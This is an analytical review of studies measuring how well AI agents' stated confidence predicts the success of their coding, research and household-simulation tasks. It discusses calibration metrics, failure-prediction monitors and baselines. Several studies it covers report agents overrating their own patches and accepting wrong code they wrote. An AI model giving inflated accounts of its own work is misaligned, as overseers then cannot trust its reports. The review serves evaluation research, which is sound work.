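Models might overestimate their success because they favour their own work. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge 25 patches from each other as well as their own. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both therefore preferred GPT's patches, which did work more often in the full sample. All four averages were too high, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

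### Estimates before, during and after the work

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals for GPT are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name of an internal option without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

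Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that seeing the work does help some models. They tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 software problems, and asked the working agent itself for its confidence. Four of the ten ranked tasks significantly better in their estimates after submission than in those after the first step. These agents could look back on their whole run, which may explain part of the difference.

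In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, average confidence fell between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. These drops were a poor guide to the outcome. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on runs that went on to succeed and by 38 points on runs that failed, when it should have fallen more on the failures. Its ECE still improved from 0.31 to 0.21, because its average confidence had moved closer to the success rate, but its ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence rose back to 61% when a fresh reviewer saw only the finished patch.

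Much of what makes a task hard is visible in advance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a trained predictor that reached a ROC-AUC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statement alone. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), a predictor that also used features of the reference solution reached 0.863. Both predictors learned from labelled outcomes, and an agent doesn't have the reference solution when it starts. Still, an untrained agent that scores 0.53 to 0.64 is probably not using much of the available information about difficulty.

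### PR-AUC when most patches fail

In the 200-task example, nine answers in ten were correct, so a random score had a PR-AUC of 0.90 with "correct" as the positive class. Here successes are the minority, and a random score gets 0.35 for GPT, 0.22 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude. GPT's PR-AUC was 0.52 for estimates made before the work and 0.42 for those made after it. Both are above GPT's baseline of 0.35, the first by a fair margin, although they would be well below the baseline in the 200-task example. Gemini's values, between 0.21 and 0.27, are about what random scores would get.

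Treating failures as the positive class would make the scores on these tasks look better, since the random baselines would be 0.65, 0.78 and 0.73. Success is the more useful positive class here for an operator who wants to accept some patches without review, because precision is then the share of accepted patches that work.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

For every model, the review that looked for bugs had a lower ECE than the ordinary review or the estimate made before the work. One possible explanation is that looking for bugs lowered all the estimates equally. For example, if working patches average 80% and failing ones 75%, subtracting ten points from every estimate gives 70% and 65%. This brings the estimates closer to a low success rate, but they separate working patches from failing ones no better than before. The other possibility is that the review found real defects,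 in which case estimates should fall more for failing patches than for working ones.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop separately for the two groups:

| Model | Drop, working patches | Drop, failing patches | p-value of difference | ROC-AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.66 to 0.53 |
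| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.24 |

GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount whether or not the patch worked, so the prompt seems only to have made it more cautious. For Gemini and Claude, the gap between working and failing patches widened, which suggests the prompt helped them detect some failures, though neither result is statistically significant. ECE improved by 0.12 or 0.13 for all three models, so it doesn't distinguish added caution from better detection.

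Some of the bugs were real. One failed patch for a library catalogue added a missing identifier to a list of default fields, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

However, the prompt could widen the gap without adding information. Suppose it turns every 90% into 85% and every 70% into 50%. If failing patches have more of the 70% estimates, their average falls further than that of passing patches, which widens the gap. ROC-AUC is a safer check because it stays the same when the ranking of patches doesn't change, as in this example. It rose for Gemini and Claude, but with only 22 and 27 successes, the rise could be due to chance.

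The same caution applies to agreement between the models. When a estimate of 50% or more counted as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before the work on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as productive disagreement. But lower estimates produce more predictions of failure, and when most patches fail, those predictions are right more often even if the reviewer is no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

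### A calibrated score that hardly helps

If the bug-finding prompt only lowers GPT's estimates, ordinary recalibration should reduce calibration error more. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated the scores from GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw score to probability. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt gave an ECE of 0.30.

The ECE of 0.01 was probably measured on the same patches used to fit the curve. The paper doesn't mention separate patches for fitting and testing, and 0.01 is suspiciously low for fresh data. Even a forecaster who knew that the true success rate was exactly 35% would typically miss the observed rate in a new sample of 100 patches by about 0.04. A nearly flat curve fitted on 100 patches and tested on another 100 would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 or a little more. That is still far better than 0.30, but an ECE of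 0.01 is unlikely on new patches.

Scaling leaves ROC-AUC near 0.58 because it doesn't reorder the patches. If the scores of working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, then with a ROC-AUC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, four-fifths of the calibrated estimates fall between about 27% and 43%. An operator who accepts patches without review only when their estimates are above 90% would have to review essentially all of them, which was hard to see from the raw scores because they looked decisive.

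For tool-using agents outside coding, too, rescaling confidence scores can change their calibration with little effect on how well they rank successes above failures. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Platt scaling of stated confidence on customer-service tasks changed ROC-AUC by about 0.3 standard errors and a proper scoring rule by about 43 standard errors.

An operator with labelled runs should therefore choose between estimates by how well they rank, and recalibrate them afterwards. Choosing by ECE can give the opposite result. When Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates from before and after GPT's work, taking the lower of the two gave the better ECE (0.32 against 0.44), but taking the higher gave the better ROC-AUC (0.68 against 0.57). The pattern also held for Claude but not for Gemini, so I would not build a system on it without a larger sample.

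Lower estimates can still be useful when an agent acts on them with a fixed threshold. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. After seeing some of their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more because they started to decline the contracts they rated lowest. Their ability to rank contracts by chance of success, measured by ROC-AUC, had hardly improved.

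### Search raises confidence and code execution lowers it

The reviewers of SWE-bench Pro patches had read-only access, and running code might have made them less confident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how web search affects stated confidence on factual questions and how a Python interpreter affects it on mathematics questions. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three set-ups: without tools, with a tool and a prompt explaining it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning had trained the model to use it. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

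| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident. Both differences, measured between no tool and trained tool use, were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute them to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, which may make the model more confident even when it hasn't found the answer.

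The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes the subject of the questions along with the tool. A better test would give the same model both tools on the same questions. Prompting the model to use code also cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so the drop in confidence at that stage might partly reflect badly written programs that kept crashing. That can't fully explain the result, because training raised accuracy to 77% and confidence on wrong answers fell further.

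Confidence on wrong answers has the same weakness as the bug-finding result, because it also falls if the model becomes less sure of everything. The trained code-using model had a ROC-AUC of 0.489 on AIME 2024, no better than guessing, and an ECE of 0.692. On the easier MATH-500, its ROC-AUC was 0.622 and its ECE was 0.151. The trained search model had a ROC-AUC of about 0.60 on both of its question sets. Running code lowered the confidence scores but did not make them clearly better at identifying wrong answers.

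Models don't reliably use a tool when they are unsure, either. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models trivia questions and a search tool, and told them that the tool returned correct answers but that they should use it only when unsure. The models' use of the tool was only moderately related to the confidence they had stated in a separate chat, and for one model it was unrelated. Decisions did match the stated probabilities in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, perhaps because the model gave its estimate and made its decision in the same conversation.

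### What stated confidence leaves out

A model's internal activations might contain information about success that its stated estimate doesn't. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tried to read this information directly from the activations in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026). Three small coding models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, attempted 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with up to ten turns for each.

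Their main method, a probe, works as follows:

1. At the end of each action, such as a command or a piece of code, record the activations in the model's last layer. Leave out the final "submit" action.
2. Average these over the run and compress the result to 64 numbers.
3. Fit a logistic regression from those numbers to success, and recalibrate its output.

A second method summarises how the activations move from step to step in 28 features. The comparison methods used only token probabilities, either as a plain average or as the 48 features from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. All four had the same labelled runs for training and were tested on held-out tasks. These are the ROC-AUCs, averaged over the three models:

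| Method | Command line | Database | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.528 | 0.554 |
| 48 token-probability features | 0.672 | 0.756 | 0.661 | 0.697 |
| Movement of activations | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.658 | 0.697 |
| Activations at actions | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.738 | 0.761 |

The probe on activations at actions beat the 48 features in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The movement of activations did no better than those features on average, so whether internal access helps depends on what the method reads.

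The gap between 0.761 and the 0.51 to 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro doesn't measure what stated confidence misses, because Mammen and colleagues didn't ask the models for a stated confidence. The models and tasks also differ, and the probe learned from hundreds of labelled outcomes. Two other studies give more direct evidence. On short questions, Alves and Vermeersch's classifier on a small model's activations ranked answers far better than the model's stated confidence did. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the spread of a 7-billion-parameter agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments, two text-based worlds and an online shop.

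In that study, the step number and output length alone had ROC-AUCs of 0.79 to 0.86, so a predictor can score well without assessing the quality of the agent's work. Activations could similarly reflect the length of the run or the difficulty of the task. A classifier trained on the text of the runs would help to show whether the activations contain information that isn't in the transcript. The probe also requires the operator to have access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial coding agents.

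### Newer agents succeed more often

Newer agents fail much less often. On SWE-bench Verified, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports success rates of 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 84.4% for GPT-6 Astra. At these rates, an agent that always states 90% confidence is nearly calibrated, even if it can't recognise any of its failures.

Something like this seems to have happened on ProgramBench, where agents have to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* compares the percentage of tests passed with the score out of 100 that agents gave their own work:

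| Agent | Tests passed | Approximate self-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.8% | 82 to 86 |

Actual performance rose by 36 points from the first row to the last, while the self-scores stayed in the eighties. Overconfidence shrank and then turned into underconfidence mainly because the work got better. The self-scores are ratings of quality, not probabilities of success, and the last two agents answered a differently worded question in a separate turn, which may have lowered their scores. Agents still made large misjudgements, as on one very large program where Opus 5 and Sol both rated their work at around 70 when it passed 7% and 14.5% of the tests, respectively.

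*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports that coding agents have improved much less at telling good code from bad than at writing it. The ten agents tested, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed about 95% of requests when given them one at a time. Each agent then reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and accepted or rejected each one. On average, the agents judged correctly 53% of the time. Seven of the ten accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the three GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

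A yes-or-no verdict has a ROC-AUC too:

ROC-AUC = (1 + share of correct code accepted − share of wrong code accepted) ÷ 2

The difference between the two shares was at most 0.15, so the best reviewer's ROC-AUC was at most 0.575. That is no better than GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, but the test was harder. Cuadron and Gupta paired each wrong implementation with a correct one of the same request by the same agent, so a reviewer couldn't score well by recognising difficult requests. The agent had also accepted the wrong implementations when it wrote them, usually with its own tests passing.

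Suppose an agent writes correct code for 950 of 1,000 requests, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct code and 85% of the wrong code. The reviewer rejects about 55 implementations, of which only seven or eight are wrong. The error rate falls from 5% before review to about 4.5% among the accepted implementations.

Undetected errors matter more when later work depends on them. In chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one, the agents finished with everything working only 51% of the time. Telling the agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and giving them one attempt at repair, raised this to 59%. Starting afresh on the same code without that message didn't help.

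## Confidence stated at every step of a long task

An operator can have an agent state its confidence at every step of a task, which adds only a line of text each time. A score given only at the end comes too late to save the cost of a failing run.

A confidence score stated at one step can mean either the chance that this action is right or the chance that the whole task will succeed. An agent looking for the year a bridge opened might be 95% sure that its next search is sensible, but only 40% sure that it will end up with the right year. The prompt has to specify which one the agent should report.

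Confidence in the whole task and confidence in a single action also need different labels. For the whole task, every step takes the final outcome of its run as its label. For a single action, someone has to decide whether it was right, which is hard when many routes lead to the same goal. ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, has a built-in planner that helps with this. Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan.

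At each step, agents stated their confidence in the action and their confidence that the task would succeed. In the last ten steps of long runs by Qwen3.5-9B, confidence in the action averaged 0.31 below the share of correct actions, while confidence in the task averaged 0.42 above the success rate. Calibration on one is therefore weak evidence of calibration on the other.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task

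Suppose a task has two steps and fails unless both are right. The agent is right 80% of the time on each step and always states 80%, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a 64% chance of success. The true chance depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same runs:

| Correlation between steps | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
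| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The product is correct only in the second row. The "both right" figures come from the formula for shared errors between two models, with the error rates replaced by the chances of being right.

Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't guarantee that the product of those confidences is calibrated. They use an extreme case in which one coin toss decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads and 0% if they need opposite sides.

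Multiplication does work if each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 72 ÷ 80 = 90% for the second step, and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The difference between this conditional chance and the ordinary one is

difference = r × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) ÷ R)

where p is the ordinary chance, R is the chance that there has been no error so far, and r is the correlation between this step being right and all earlier steps being right. The last factor is 0.5 when R is 0.8 and 2 when R is 0.2. The same correlation therefore matters four times as much late in a long run.

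On ALFWorld, success at different steps was positively correlated. The measured success rates of the first 20 steps multiply to 49.0%, but Qwen3.5-9B completed all 20 without an error 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual rate was 27.4%.

A larger problem with stated confidence is that overconfidence compounds across steps. If an agent states 95% confidence on each of four independent steps but has an 80% chance of being right on each, its stated confidence implies an 81% chance of getting all four right, when the true chance is 41%. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four separate questions. The expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for individual steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the step confidences. In the one condition where errors were correlated, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation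 did.

Real agents can also repair mistakes, so one wrong step doesn't always mean failure. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the agent got back to where it had been about 60% of the time, but it completed the task in only 8% to 10% of these runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error. The average confidence in the action that caused the first error was about 85%.

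### Checkpoint-based ECE

An agent's confidence that the whole task will succeed can be tested using only final outcomes, without multiplying its confidence in individual steps. Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (ECE), which pairs the forecast at each chosen checkpoint in a run with that run's final outcome. It then applies the usual ECE formula to all the forecasts together.

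A low value can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always states 50%, and the operator checks 100 runs at step 1 and the 50 that are still going at step 20:

| Checkpoint | Forecasts | From successful runs | Error in the stated 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 10 points too low |
| Step 20 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 20 points too high |
| Pooled | 150 | 75 (50%) | none |

The pooled ECE is zero, although the agent is wrong at both checkpoints. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that got that far. They measured it on HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps, and on ALFWorld, with at most 50:

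| Model and task | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four configurations were overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the limit fail, but the forecasts didn't drop accordingly. Llama's average forecast must have risen, from about 0.6 to at least 0.83.

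Recalibration on pooled forecasts doesn't remove the late gaps. For Qwen2.5-32B, isotonic regression left them almost unchanged, though it lowered the checkpoint ECE from 0.125 to 0.028.

The ECE of the worst step isn't a reliable alternative, because small groups produce large values by chance. Qwen2.5-32B's worst step had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled value, but the median ratio was 2.2 in simulations of a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same group sizes. The signed gap is easier to estimate from few runs and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

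### A baseline that knows only the step number

Lin and colleagues compared each forecast with a logistic regression whose only real information was the current step number:

| Model and task | Score | Checkpoint ECE | Brier | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
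| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number did clearly better than stated confidence on every metric. Llama's stated confidence ranked steps worse than chance, presumably because it rose as failing runs went on. On HotpotQA, the differences between the two for Qwen2.5-32B were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's HotpotQA runs were so short and uniform that the step number ranked steps no better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.495). Its stated confidence ranked them significantly better but was much worse calibrated than the step number.

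The baseline had an advantage on calibration because it was fitted to labelled runs and the agents' forecasts were not. Recalibrating Llama's forecasts removed that advantage and brought their ECE below 0.001. But the recalibrated forecasts were in effect a constant 11%, with a ROC-AUC of 0.498, and their Brier score of 0.098 was still worse than the step-number baseline's 0.089.

Run length alone can produce a high ROC-AUC. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps, another fails after 50, and the score is minus the step number. Comparing every step of the successful run with every step of the failed one gives 500 pairs. The successful run's step has the higher score in 445 pairs and ties in 10, so ROC-AUC is (445 + 5) ÷ 500 = 0.90. But the two runs have the same score at every step they share, so an operator at step 5 can't use it to predict which run will fail.

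The total length of a run is an even stronger predictor of success. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of runs that took three steps and 13% of those that reached the limit of six. Adding total length to the baseline raised its ROC-AUC from 0.562 to 0.645. But a live monitor couldn't use total length, or progress measured as a fraction of it, because neither is known until the run ends.

Longer runs aren't always more likely to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were often longer.

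### Multiplying confidences and multiplying random numbers

The product of step confidences shrinks with every step, so it reflects run length even if the confidences are uninformative. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested how much this matters. GPT-5.1 attempted 100 tasks in each of three environments: ALFWorld, the WebShop shopping tasks and REAL, a set of simulated websites. Matsnev repeated this with three prompts that asked for confidence at every step.

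Matsnev then replaced each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 and averaged the results over 50 draws. Another comparison used one divided by the number of steps. These are the ROC-AUCs for predicting success, averaged over the three prompts:

| Score for the whole run | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.924 | 0.836 | 0.538 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.933 | 0.773 | 0.485 |
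| 1 ÷ number of steps | 0.975 | 0.799 | 0.473 |

The product of the stated confidences reached a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on ALFWorld, but random numbers did equally well and the number of steps did better. On WebShop, the stated confidences seem to have added a little. On REAL, where the number of steps was uninformative, the product was close to chance for two of the prompts and reached 0.657 for the third.

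Matsnev's formula takes the root of the product, which would make it a kind of average and remove most of the effect of length, but the results fit a plain product. With one prompt, the random scores had an ECE of 0.565 on ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time. An ECE that close to the success rate means that nearly all the scores were close to zero, which is what multiplying many random numbers between 0 and 1 produces.

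The confidence stated at the last step also did well on ALFWorld, with ROC-AUCs of 0.85 to 0.95, but the number of steps did better with every prompt. The number of steps may also partly explain why stated confidence and agreement at shared states scored high on ALFWorld in the earlier comparison of tool-using agents.

### Halfway through a run and at the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models to state their confidence at every step of deep-research tasks, which require many web searches. At the last step, stated confidence averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.85 across three benchmarks. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any score based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all of them stayed below 0.70 until at least 90% of the way through. Stated confidence at the halfway point averaged 77%, while 31% of the runs succeeded.

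They attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. In one example, an agent searching for a headmaster who became an ambassador was 70% confident in a line of search that it soon dropped. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction. Before the last change, confidence was only weakly related to the outcome. The relationship was stronger afterwards, including among tasks of similar difficulty.

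On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, stated confidence was more informative halfway through, with ROC-AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so early mistakes persist and agents switch direction less. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

For two models, Li and colleagues also compared the final-step score with ten voting scores based on agreement across eight runs. A single final-step score beat all ten on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, but some of the voting scores were better on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions.

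In deep research tasks, restarting the agent when its final confidence was below 90% gave higher accuracy than having it stop and reconsider during the run, with a similar number of steps.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

Early forecasts might improve if training rewarded them. Most such training concerns single answers, but in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* Hathidara rewarded confidence at each step according to how the whole run ended. The main part of the reward is one minus the Brier penalty:

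reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success at that point. For example, if the chance of success is 30%, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 90% gives 0.43. A separate, smaller reward encourages the model to write the number in a readable format.

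Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and the text adventure games of TextWorld. The model wrote an action and a confidence for each recorded situation, but its actions were never carried out. The training method sampled eight replies to each situation and reinforced those that earned more than the average reward of the eight.

The table compares the trained confidence with a regression that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. For the last column, Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that those two features could predict and scored the remainder.

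| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length | Trained, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training raised ROC-AUC a lot in all three environments, but the simple regression did better in two of them. The remainder was close to chance before training (0.48 to 0.53) and above chance after it, so the model learned something besides run length. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes. With one recorded run per task, the test also can't show whether the model had learned to recognise failing runs or just hard tasks.

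### Comparing attempts at the same task

Like run length, task difficulty can inflate ROC-AUC, as the simulated questions with ten answers each showed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example from real runs, in which an agent solved one software task nine times in ten and another once in ten. Scoring every run with its task's success rate gives a ROC-AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 within either task.

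In the large collections of runs analysed there, over 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the usual ROC-AUC compared runs from different tasks or different models. A score based only on how often the same model failed on the same task reached 0.945, but monitors that read the early turns of a run had ROC-AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

To separate these effects, Hathidara trained the agent again on live ALFWorld runs, with several attempts at each task, and calculated ROC-AUC in four ways:

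- Pooled ROC-AUC compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one.
- Between-task ROC-AUC replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- Within-task ROC-AUC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task.
- Depth-matched ROC-AUC compares those attempts only at the same step number, which removes both difficulty and run length.

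Training used four versions of the reward, which explains the ranges in the last column:

| Comparison | Steps | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Depth-matched | All | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

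The pooled gain over the first three steps was statistically significant for all four versions. A score based only on the step number gets 0.5 over those steps, so run length can't explain the gain. But no version significantly improved the within-task or depth-matched figures. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

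The agent could still tell attempts apart to some extent in the strictest comparison, with a depth-matched figure of 0.633 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.72, which excludes chance), but it had this ability before training. The within-task comparisons of trained and untrained agents used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they might not have detected a modest improvement.

In TextWorld, live training raised within-task ROC-AUC over the first three steps by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130). But the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.506, compared with 0.517 for a control trained only on the format. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward, since the trained agent may also have produced readable confidences more often in the early steps.

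Training improved calibration on ALFWorld, but over all steps the trained agents scored no better than a constant forecast would. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only about 5% of these steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs are much longer. A constant forecast at that rate would have an ECE near zero and the same Brier scores as the trained agents. Over the first three steps, the trained agents had slightly better Brier scores than a constant forecast, at 0.137 to 0.157 against roughly 0.151 to 0.162.

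### Baselines for claims about step confidence

The right baseline depends on what the operator will use the score for:

| Use of the score | What it should beat |
|---|---|
| Reading it as a probability | A constant at the base rate and a forecast from the step number, on the Brier score |
| Choosing which tasks to attempt | A predictor that sees only the task description or earlier results on the task |
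| Stopping a run in progress | The step number and output length so far, and a ROC-AUC of 0.5 between attempts at the same task and step |
| Judging a finished run | The total number of steps and, for a product of confidences, a product of random numbers |

A monitor that predicts better than chance which runs of the same task will fail may still not justify stopping runs early, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget and found that early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's within-task ROC-AUC was at least 0.84 to 0.93.

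## Tied scores and scarce errors in published comparisons

A baseline is useful only if the metric scores it correctly. When many runs share a confidence score, some common ways of computing PR-AUC rate a constant score above scores that carry real information. On benchmarks where models rarely fail, there are too few errors to show which of two scores is better. In several published comparisons, the winner depends on how the analyst handled ties or on a few errors.

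### A good ranking with six thresholds

Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three datasets of two-way classification questions, which gave 25 usable model-dataset pairs. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and in MNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The score had to separate the two classes of question, so "positive" here means one of the two possible answers (such as "yes"), not a correct answer.

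A stated confidence refers to whichever answer the model chose, so they first converted it:

probability of "yes" = c if the model answers "yes", or 1 − c if it answers "no"

A "no" at 95% confidence becomes 0.05. An operator deciding which answers to accept without review uses the confidence in the chosen answer, so 0.05 and 0.95 count as the same level. On that scale, stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the cases shared the most common value. GPT-4o mini used only two levels on MNLI, so an operator could accept either every answer or one fixed portion of them.

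The ranking looked much better than the choice of thresholds. PR-AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but 62% to 66% of the cases were positive, so random scores would get 0.62 to 0.66. Normalising PR-AUC by subtracting the positive rate and dividing by one minus that rate widened the range to 0.41 to 0.95. Sun and colleagues describe the weakest scores, near 0.41, as moderately above chance, which would be right if an uninformative score always got 0.

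### What a constant score gets

GPT-5 nano gave the same confidence on every case in all three datasets. It seems to have given the same answer every time too, in which case its accuracy equals the positive rate. Such a score can't rank anything, yet its reported PR-AUC was above 0.8:

| Dataset | Positive rate | Reported PR-AUC | (1 + positive rate) ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.8115 |
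| MNLI | 0.660 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| PubMedQA | 0.622 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The last column is the value that straight-line interpolation gives. A constant score has a single threshold, which flags every case, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the positive rate. Software that starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, then draws a straight line to that point, gets an area of (1 + positive rate) ÷ 2. The normalised value is then

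((1 + π)/2 − π) ÷ (1 − π) = 0.5

where π is the positive rate. A constant score gets 0.5 on this scale whatever the positive rate is. Two real scores, those of Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI and Gemini 2.5 Flash on PubMedQA, had normalised values of about 0.41, so both did worse than a constant. This doesn't prove that they ranked cases worse than chance, since a random score with many distinct values would get about 0. It does mean that 0.41 can't be read as "moderately above chance".

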